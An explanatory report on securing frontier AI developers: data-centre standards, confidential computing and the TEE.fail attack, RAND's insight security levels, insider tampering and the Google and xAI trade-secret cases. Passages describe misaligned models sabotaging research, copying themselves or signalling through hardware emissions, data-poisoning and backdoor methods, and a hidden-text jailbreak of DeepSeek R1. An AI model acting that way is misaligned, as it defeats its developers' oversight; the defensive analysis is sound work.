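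Servers that process the most sensitive models also need shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power. The shielding is partly meant to stop eavesdroppers, but Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could communicate covertly by varying its hardware's emissions. They have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

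**Networks.** The SL5 network is air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. Inside it, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", each within a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, as in RAND's SL4, but the task force has not yet set a figure. Staff have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted drives. Cables carrying enclave traffic out of a Red Zone run through hardened or alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the data.

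This would be hard on a developer that trains one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange data continually during training. The draft concedes that its rules may make such training infeasible. It speculatively suggests that some kinds of training could instead exchange updates once a day on physical drives.

**Hardware supply.** A spy who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass every later safeguard. Developers therefore have to keep an inventory of suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors, and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Before accepting AI chips, they test a sample to confirm that the chips reject unauthorised software and block the rest of the server from accessing their memory. While a chip's design can still change, developers also have to tell the chip maker which protections they need.

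The draft has large gaps, many of which it lists. It leaves undecided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that protected areas share. It treats misaligned AI models, which might try to sabotage research or copy themselves elsewhere, as insider threats, but postpones specific measures against them. It does not cover military attack, and it does not divide the work between developer and host, although the NIST catalogue says that purchase contracts should identify the responsible parties.

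Certification is a more basic weakness. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether a secure room meets the rules, whereas an official body decides this for a government site. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance, and there is good reason to doubt it, because the company would lose months of computing time if it did not certify its own building.

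The task force's draft does not estimate the cost. The best available indication is Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites. Nevo thinks the US government should own these sites and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with its national laboratories. Protective features in chips take years to develop, and companies cannot quickly convert an ordinary building into a secure site.

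In a May 2025 talk (Thiergart, *Security*, 2025), Thiergart said that the effort was "probably about three years late" and informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Thiergart also doubted that leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside the servers. The later draft allows offices in cities such as San Francisco if they meet the same standards as the data centre. The group has since begun prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme.

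### How confidential computing works

Guards and fences do little to protect a developer from the company that employs the guards. Confidential computing is meant to fill this gap by letting the developer run a model on a machine without trusting its operator. The details differ between products, but the process is roughly this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor, along with a way for outsiders to verify signatures from it.
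2. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave. It encrypts what it stores there in memory and blocks access by other software, including the operating system and the cloud company's management tools.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software inside the protected area and signs it. This signed statement, called an attestation, is evidence of which software is running and on what kind of machine.
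4. The developer's key server, which can be in another building or country, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If both are correct, it sends the key to the weights.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model. AI chips do most of the calculation, so they need protection and an attestation of their own.

According to SecurityWeek, these systems should withstand attackers who control the host's software, and even malicious insiders. They depend heavily on the fourth step, because the key server cannot inspect the machine directly and must rely on the attestation alone. Anyone who steals an attestation key can therefore make an unprotected machine look protected.

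### Reading encrypted memory for under $1,000

*TEE.fail* (October 2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, showed how to steal such keys. The researchers built an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. The parts cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of similar equipment at about $170,000, which made the attack seem practical only for well-funded laboratories.

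The recorded traffic is encrypted, but when the processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted versions are identical. The researchers used these repetitions to match encrypted patterns to known values and gradually work out secrets. They extracted keys from the protected environments of both Intel and AMD, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). They then used stolen attestation keys to defeat the confidential computing on Nvidia's AI chips, so that a customer's AI program could run without its intended protection.

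The TEE.fail attack on secure enclaves takes about three minutes, but the attacker needs physical access to the inside of the server and control of the core of its operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). TEE.fail works on DDR5, the current type of memory, whereas Battering RAM and Wiretap, two attacks from the preceding weeks, worked only on an older type.

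Intel (2025) replied to the new research that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. The vendors have a point, since they never promised to withstand someone taking a server apart, and most data centres don't let strangers near their servers. For a developer that rents machines, though, the most likely attacker is someone involved in running them. A technician with administrator's rights, or a cloud company acting on a government's orders, could have both the physical access and the control of the operating system.

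Encryption during use therefore still depends on guarding the machine. It is still worth having because a thief must be able to open the server's case as well as take over its software. The developer needs the host to escort technicians, seal the servers and investigate any that someone has opened. The developer can also set its key server to accept only particular machines in known locations, so that a key stolen from a server elsewhere is useless.

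As a more lasting remedy, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for AI chips that control their own protection without relying on the server's main processor and resist tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not meet this standard because they depend on the main processor for part of their protection, and commercial products generally exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover. The task force does not know whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

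### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company. AWS said that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

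The drones damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that banking and payment services failed. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Later that month, AWS confirmed another disruption in Bahrain after nearby drone activity, but did not say whether its buildings had been directly damaged (Capacity, *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity*, 2026).

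Cloud companies plan for accidents by dividing each region into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. The first strikes took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline. In Bahrain the damage spread across several zones, which was too much for services designed to survive the loss of one, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

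Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that on 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirates zones. The Bahrain region was effectively offline, and AWS gave no date for its return. Most customers had resumed work in other regions by then, using backups or data they could still copy. How long a customer's outage lasted therefore depended largely on whether it had kept a copy elsewhere before the war.

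A frontier developer faces a harder version of that decision. Keeping the only copy of the weights in one region risks losing a model that took months to train, but each extra copy creates another site to guard against theft. An encrypted backup in a distant country, with the key stored elsewhere, reduces both risks but does not replace lost chips. Computing capacity is scarce, as the head of one AWS partner firm told Haranas, so a developer that loses tens of thousands of processors may have nowhere to continue its training run.

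Neither the developer nor the host can shoot down drones, so they depend on the government of the country where the servers are for air defence. A developer therefore has a security reason to consider a country's enemies, as well as its electricity prices, when choosing where to build. Developers and hosts can also spread their capacity over several countries and strengthen the buildings. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centres.

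## Limits on what staff can see, change and take

Guards and sealed servers keep strangers away from a developer's machines but offer little protection against the people who work on those machines every day. An employee can alter a model, or take away an idea without copying any files. Developers try to prevent both by limiting what each person can see and change, and by vetting the people they trust with the most sensitive work.

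### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

On 20 July 2026, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, its scale for protecting know-how. Know-how here includes methods for designing or training a model and for making a finished model cheaper to run, but not weights, raw data or public knowledge.

These methods are valuable. According to RAND, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief can use stolen weights immediately but gets only one model, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if they have the chips, data and engineers to apply it. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. Someone who had stolen that technique before its publication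 could have made all their own models more useful.

A thief needs only one copy of an insight, whether in code, a slide, a chat message or someone's memory. Even the most valuable ideas can be short. RAND's experts said the attention mechanism, the idea behind most current language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a model learns much faster if one kind of data is held back until the end of training. At a conference dinner, a friendly stranger mentions having tried that data at the start of training and given up. The researcher explains the mistake. Spies call this technique elicitation, and the researcher may never realise it has happened. A rival could test the idea the following week. The limits on outgoing data that make stealing weights slow at RAND's higher levels would not detect a secret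 short enough to say in one sentence.

Someone who glimpsed the researcher's laptop on a train could learn just as much. RAND cites experiments from 2016 in which testers at 46 companies tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

### The 44 attack vectors

RAND held a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025 and interviewed eight people in more depth. The experts judged which grades of attacker could carry out each attack. RAND kept the nine categories and 38 attack vectors from its 2024 work. The six new vectors, in italics below, matter because people can see, hear and repeat an idea.

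| Category | Number | Attack vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Using flaws that have a fix, flaws without a complete fix, and flaws unknown to the vendor |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Tricking staff, finding exposed passwords, turning limited access into wider access |
| Undermining access control | 2 | Breaking the login or encryption system, stealing a secret it depends on |
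| Bypassing access control | 2 | Finding a badly configured system or a less secure copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, prompts that make a model run code, reconstructing a model from its answers, coding assistants that reveal restricted work, *poisoning a model so that it later leaks secrets* |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribery, extortion, seduction, planted job candidates, pressure on the whole company, *former employees*, *elicitation* |
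| Access to data or networks | 9 | *Surveillance from outside*, *surveillance from inside*, reflections and vibrations, hijacked cameras and microphones, reaching isolated networks, attacking network equipment, attacking nearby devices, reading electronic emissions, wiretaps |
| Physical access | 9 | Devices in homes and hotels, planted USB sticks, direct access to machines, removal of equipment, defeating electronic locks, armed break-in, military seizure, opening protected hardware, *looking over someone's shoulder* |
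| Supply chain | 4 | Compromised equipment and services, suppliers who hold information, front companies, tampered outside code |

The experts worried most about human intelligence (gathering secrets through people), including from employees who give secrets away by accident. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampered open-source software. These attacks need little skill because they depend on the defender's mistakes.

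The ratings warrant caution. RAND refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartments and contains no scores, so outsiders cannot check how closely the experts agreed. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research, although the restrictions below would fall mainly on researchers.

### One request at five security levels

RAND's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match its five grades of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and the measures for protecting weights at the same level. A developer can still aim for a higher level for its weights than for its insights.

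RAND shows how the levels differ by following a request from a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a secret training recipe that saves a great deal of computing power, and Chen needs to know how well it works with different mixes of data. At a company with no safeguards, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.

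At ISL1, the company keeps its experimental models off the public internet, monitors laptops and networks for intruders, and has staff sign confidentiality agreements that cover insights. But it doesn't restrict access between teams, so Chen can open the other team's files and read the entire recipe, and so can a hacker who steals any employee's password.

At ISL2, staff begin to share sensitive work only with people who need it. Chen asks her manager, and the other team's leader sends a summary of how the data mix affects the results. The company also encrypts its laptops, manages staff phones, trains researchers to expect attempts at theft, and promptly revokes access when people leave. The separation between teams still depends on managers' judgement.

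At ISL3, the company creates formal compartments with codewords and software-enforced lists of authorised people. Someone in the recipe's compartment writes Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything before. Staff cannot use personal devices or USB sticks for this work, and they must clear their desks and whiteboards. The company screens recruits in sensitive roles and uses software that learns each employee's usual behaviour and flags deviations from it.

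At ISL4, every compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls all of Chen's servers learns nothing about the recipe. Two people must approve her request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. The company also plants slightly altered versions of its secrets, known as canary traps, to trace leaks. Sensitive conversations take place in soundproof rooms. Staff must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, get approval for foreign travel, and take holidays, during which a stand-in may notice misconduct.

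At ISL5, the most sensitive compartments share no staff, networks or supply chains. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator without access to technical content passes on her request. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and then two people carry it across on a drive. Nobody works on insights from home, and some staff may have to live on or beside the site.

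RAND considers ISL1 and ISL2 ordinary good practice and compares ISL3 to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. Some developers have begun dividing up their offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Financial Times reporting that OpenAI has "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and that even Meta's senior vice-presidents need approval to enter its Superintelligence Lab building. Visible barriers like these do not show whether a company also restricts access to its documents and chat channels.

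The experts agreed that compartments are essential for protecting ideas but disagreed about physical measures. Several from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential for defending against states. Both groups agreed that the higher levels would be very disruptive. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and the colleague who writes Chen's summary may leave out the detail that would have solved her problem.

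Compartments also cannot remove what an employee already knows. The person who invented the recipe knows it whatever the level of restriction, and can resign. RAND's remedies for former employees are confidentiality agreements, exit screening and reminders of their obligations, all weaker than a locked server. The case for ISL4 is therefore strongest for complicated methods that no one person fully knows and that rivals are unlikely to discover soon. For a simple trick that other companies will find within weeks, the restrictions could easily do more harm than the theft.

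### How to stop an insider from altering a model

RAND's work on insiders is almost entirely about theft. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) deals with insiders who alter a model. A saboteur might simply make the model less capable. More worryingly, an insider could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. In future, an insider could also add a "secret loyalty" that makes the model work for someone else's interests in many situations. Banerjee and Aarne think backdoors are already feasible, but that current models lack the abilities needed for the most sophisticated secret loyalties.

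Suppose an engineer wants a coding model to introduce subtle security flaws whenever it works on a particular bank's software. The easiest way is probably to tamper with the data used in post-training, when a developer shapes a model's behaviour with smaller sets of examples and feedback. Outsiders can rarely reach this data, but an insider can, and can also study the company's filters to learn what they miss. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully than text from the internet because they underestimate the threat from their own staff.

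Under two-person control, a second person has to approve any change an engineer makes to the training code or data. The system itself should reject unapproved changes, and the reviewer needs enough time to examine each change and enough expertise to understand it.

Separation of duties divides the work of training a model among several people. Whoever assembles the data should not also launch the training run, evaluate the finished model or manage the logs. A malicious engineer would then need accomplices in several teams or have to deceive them all.

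Signed records link each stage of training to the next. Before a stage begins, software calculates a fingerprint of the starting weights, the data and the code. Afterwards it calculates one for the new weights and signs the record with a protected key. The next stage begins only if its starting weights match the last approved fingerprint, and the servers make the same check before they run the finished model. If an engineer secretly trains an altered copy and swaps it in, its fingerprint will not match the approved one.

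Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most promising defence against such a swap. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, also recommends signed records, partly because nobody can check weights one entry at a time. The logs need protection from the people whose actions they record. *Secretly Loyal AIs* recommends tamper-proof logging and approval by several people for critical updates, and RAND's ISL4 calls for write-once storage.

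Direct damage to the weights is easier to detect. If someone adds random noise to them, the model's error rate jumps, which the developer can see by comparing the model with earlier checkpoints.

### Hidden changes that would get through

A signature proves that a file is the one the company approved, but the approved file may already be poisoned. An attacker can plant text on public websites and wait for the developer to collect it, so that the data is already poisoned when the developer first records it. Banerjee and Aarne note that Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator hid text in public code that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the hidden text let users get around the model's safeguards.

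A second reviewer may also see nothing wrong. When researchers tested an attack called Phantom Transfer, they told an AI judge exactly how the poisoning worked and what behaviour it would cause, yet the judge still could not filter out the poisoned examples. With another method, inductive backdoors, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the training data, because the model infers both from other examples. Two-person control would stop an engineer who wrote the bank's name next to flawed code, but probably not one who used these methods.

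The safeguards also depend on honest executives, who can often override security controls, describe unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Banerjee and Aarne therefore single them out as insiders who need particular scrutiny. Junior engineers are also a risk because they handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention. Two reviewers who collude could defeat the process without any special authority.

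Testing the finished model can also catch the change. Anthropic checked whether its pre-release audit would identify three sabotaging models. Its automated auditor found only one, and a human who read the most suspicious transcripts caught the other two. That result supports human review, but the sabotage in those models was overt. A model that misbehaves only when it sees one bank's software could pass every test that doesn't include that software, so Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to monitor models after release and block harmful actions as they occur.

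After someone discovers a backdoor, investigators can still use good records to find out which data entered the model, who approved it, and which checkpoints predate the backdoor. Prosecution could be harder. US espionage law clearly applies if a foreign government is involved, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether computer-crime law covers employees who use their authorized access to subvert a model.

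### The case for vetting by risk

These systems all leave a few people able to approve changes or open the weights, so developers want to know whom they are hiring. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing, quoted by Constantin, that it expects to remain a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". An identity check can expose a false name, but it is much harder to decide what to do about someone who uses their real name and has family or colleagues in a rival country.

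On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. Both measures lasted until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

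Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a legal commentary published after the dispute, argues for screening people according to the harm their access could cause. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Defence and chip companies have managed this for decades with technology control plans, which set out who may see what and under which conditions. The commentary would have AI developers adapt these plans in three tiers:

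- Most employees would have only their immigration status checked and their names compared with government lists.
- People who use unreleased models or test them for weapons or hacking abilities would also answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face checks based on those for government clearances, including foreign influence and money problems, with continued monitoring afterwards.

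Under this approach, a person's contacts and conduct matter more than their nationality, though there would be exceptions. Some work would need an export licence, which requires a separate application for each person, and US policy under its arms rules is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Companies might therefore have to keep Chinese nationals out of certain weapons tests.

### The case for stricter clearance

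According to Just Security, members of the US administration had suggested going further by barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June. ISL5, which RAND designed to resist the most capable states, similarly limits some insights to people cleared under a single national system, such as cleared Americans, and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff.

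The best argument for stricter clearance is that a company's own screening is limited. Employers cannot search intelligence files. A foreign government can threaten even a loyal employee's parents, and nobody can recall a leaked idea. The threat also appears to be growing. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found more frequent and aggressive spying on leading AI companies, while the administration had disbanded a strike force against technology theft.

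The same investigation found that the threat came from Russia, Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China, so a rule aimed at one nationality would miss much of it. Citizenship and clearance are not reliable protection either. RAND's examples of recruited insiders include two cleared American officials, Ana Montes, who spied out of conviction, and Robert Hanssen, who did it for money. Stricter clearance makes most sense for the few people who could take the weights or a whole set of secret methods, and is much harder to justify for everyone who uses an unreleased model.

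### Discrimination, lost recruits and slower research

US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and it protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination over citizenship. There are exceptions for some national security requirements and for cases where another law or a government contract requires citizenship. A developer that excluded people of one nationality on its own initiative could therefore face lawsuits that a defence contractor following a government rule would not.

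Even a neutral test can burden one group more than others. For example, a researcher who phones parents in China every week has continuing foreign contacts, while a colleague from Ohio may have none. Many academics are worried by the example of the first Trump administration's China Initiative. C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that investigates people for US clearances, told C4ISRNET that automated tools can find patterns but that human analysts have to judge context and intent.

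Privacy law can also limit how companies screen candidates. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm for an investigative report must tell the candidate what the report will cover, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it assesses. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for a few sensitive jobs. Either change would make it harder for a candidate to challenge an unfair assessment.

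Developers could also lose researchers they need. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. That figure includes people who have since become citizens, so it overstates how many a ban would exclude, but many others might read the ban as a sign that they were unwelcome. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) similarly argues that a scientist denied a government research grant over affiliations still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere, possibly from a rival government.

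Tight secrecy also affects the people who stay. ISL4 requires the company to review papers, blog posts and social media whenever they might touch on a sensitive insight. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential early paper on learning from human feedback that others built on. A reviewer trained to spot valuable secrets would have had good reason to block that paper.

### Secrecy and whistleblowers

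RAND asks companies to give staff a protected way to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, from ISL2 upwards. It does not explain how this would work alongside the surveillance it adds at ISL4. At that level, the company may be analysing the content of employees' messages, their building entry records and their unusual meetings. Its marked documents and canary traps can identify the source of a leak, but they do not show whether that person was helping a spy or warning a regulator.

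The conflict is sharpest when the dangerous insider is an executive. If a chief executive orders engineers to give a model a hidden loyalty, the change may have all the usual approvals, and a report from an engineer is the most likely way for anyone to find out. Engineers will hesitate to report it if the report goes to people who answer to the same executive, or if the security team can see who contacted whom. Strict compartments make the change even harder to detect, because each engineer may see only a part that looks harmless.

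A developer can keep surveillance while reducing its conflict with whistleblowing. It can let staff report to an independent board member or an outside body that is allowed to receive secrets, and forbid its investigators from tracing those reports. It can also log searches of employees' messages and have someone outside management review the log. Legal protection for whistleblowers helps after retaliation, but employees need to trust the channel before they report.

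### How defence contractors handle insider threats

American companies with access to classified information already have to run insider-threat programmes. Each company appoints a senior official, who must be a US citizen with a clearance. It also collects and reports signs that someone may be a threat, monitors activity on its classified systems, and inspects itself annually. Employees with clearances receive training before they get access and every year afterwards.

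The day-to-day measures resemble RAND's ISL3, but the government, not the contractor, investigates each person and decides who receives a clearance. It also inspects the contractor, which can lose its classified work if its security is poor. A frontier developer normally makes these decisions itself. A classified contract does not change that for its other work, because the rules cover only the government's secrets. Unclassified weights and training methods fall outside the rules, even if they are worth billions of dollars.

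The government might take on part of this role for AI. Just Security reports that under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, defence and intelligence agencies may offer willing AI companies help with personnel vetting, among other services. This would give developers access to information they cannot obtain themselves, but it would be voluntary and would not by itself create an inspector.

### Counterintelligence hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI

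Developers are hiring counterintelligence staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment data. The 2026 figures run only to mid-November.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not reported | 9 | 22 |

Both companies more than doubled their hiring in a year. Most salaries ranged from $200,000 to $500,000, and a former Secret Service agent told Reuters there were too few experienced people to meet demand. The increase began before prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of planting a listening device in October 2026, so that case cannot explain all of it.

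The job advertisements show that the companies want more experience as well as more people. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese business report, compares two OpenAI advertisements. In early 2024, the company wanted an internal risk investigator with at least three years' experience. It now wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government clearance, who will look for threats from staff, outside attackers and suppliers.

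These counts are a rough measure of effort. They show how many people joined each year, but not how many left or how large the teams are. Without total staff numbers, they also can't show whether security grew faster than the rest of the company. The category is also broad. One job Anthropic advertised was for an engineer who tracks foreign hacking groups, which is different from watching for a bribed colleague.

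The companies may also have reasons other than security to hire from intelligence agencies. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the rush for former intelligence staff to AI companies' pursuit of contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A former official can help to catch spies and to win such contracts, so the number of hires doesn't show which purpose they serve. Better evidence of security would be how quickly the new teams detect a tester posing as a bribed employee, and whether they have the authority to investigate an executive.

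## The Google and xAI trade-secret cases

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent almost a year uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. Google discovered this 19 months after the first upload. Because the case went to trial, Google's security staff had to explain in court why they had missed it. xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in 2025 over a similar departure, but the public account of that case comes mostly from xAI.

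### What Ding could open and what he took

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on software that helps AI chips run efficiently. Google designs some of these chips, called TPUs, and buys others, called GPUs. The job gave Ding authorised access to confidential material on the chips, the software that manages them and the models that run on them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024).

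It is unclear how tightly Google limited that access. Prosecutors said that only staff who needed the most sensitive documents for their work could open them. Ding's lawyers replied that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files he took, and that Google labelled its secrets incoherently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Both sides had a motive to exaggerate, because information is a trade secret under US law only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it.

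On 21 May 2022, Ding uploaded 129 files to his personal Google Drive. That same month, he spoke by video with the chairman of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. By July he had uploaded nearly 600 files, and he continued until the following spring. The official count grew with the investigation, from more than 500 files in the first indictment to more than 1,000 in the second. According to The Wire China, a business magazine, prosecutors at trial put the total at over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages. They argued that 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

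Those documents described the design of Google's chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of the chips work as one supercomputer. Ding took know-how that could help a rival build the machines that train models. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

### What the monitoring missed

Google used software to detect confidential files leaving its network. Ding got past it by pasting text and screenshots into a notes app on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs before uploading them. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that this removed details, such as a document's author and original folder, that the software used to recognise sensitive material. Google's tools also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, far too many for people to check.

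Google's employment agreement banned outside work that competed with its business, but the company depended on staff to disclose such work. In June 2022 Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. Starting that October, he spent almost five months in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips, and he did not tell Google about either company.

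Ding went back to China in late 2023 to raise money and left his badge with his intern, who scanned it at the office from time to time so that Ding appeared to be at work. The intern testified that colleagues often did this for one another after Google began requiring attendance. Google's systems compared the location of an employee's badge scans with that of their network connection, and prosecutors listed this comparison among the company's safeguards. But no one flagged that Ding's badge was in California while his laptop was in China.

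Google had its best chance to catch Ding that December, when it noticed that he had uploaded another 66 files. Some contained information about employees, so investigators suspected he might be leaving and planning to recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed a statement saying he had deleted all his copies, and Fuller closed the case without finding the 14,000 pages from the year before.

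### How Google found out

Around 29 December, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had appeared as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor event in Beijing five weeks earlier. In his slides, he had promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Google suspended his network access about an hour after the tip, then searched its records and found the earlier uploads. It did not fully lock his laptop until the next morning. By then Ding had entered the office with a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from it, but the logs recorded the deletion.

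Ding had already resigned and held a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January, and agents searched his home and took his passport the next day. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a two-day delay might have let him avoid trial in an American court.

### Conviction, partial acquittal and sentence

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, officials called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

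On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven economic espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Those counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors had pointed to his application to a Shanghai government talent programme and his plans to work with two state-controlled organisations, but Chhabria ruled this evidence insufficient. The theft convictions stood. In an earlier order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

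On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each theft count carried up to ten years. He must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). By October he was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

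### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and helped train its Grok models. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On 1 August, his last day, he certified in writing that he had returned everything.

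xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from its security software. It also says that Li admitted the copying in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, and admitted deleting logs and renaming files to hide it. A signed admission would be strong evidence, but a complaint gives only one side's description of it. xAI later alleged that Li had uploaded all of Grok's source code and opened the accounts holding it from OpenAI's network, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden.

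Reuters (2025) reported that in September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. Such an order limits possible harm while a case continues and does not decide who is right.

xAI also sued OpenAI itself, and lost. Lin dismissed that suit for good in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Lin considered it routine for an employer to ask candidates about past projects, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reported. The ruling did not settle whether Li took the files, which is the subject of the separate suit against him.

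### Which safeguards would have helped

| Safeguard | Google | xAI, by its own account | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Existed, but possibly loose | Existed, but Li worked on every part of the system | Narrower access to designs and code |
| Monitoring of copying | Logged the uploads but missed most of them | Found the copying after 17 days | Blocking transfers to personal storage |
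| Checks on outside work | A rule that relied on disclosure | Background checks, but no check for a new job | Repeated screening of staff with sensitive access |
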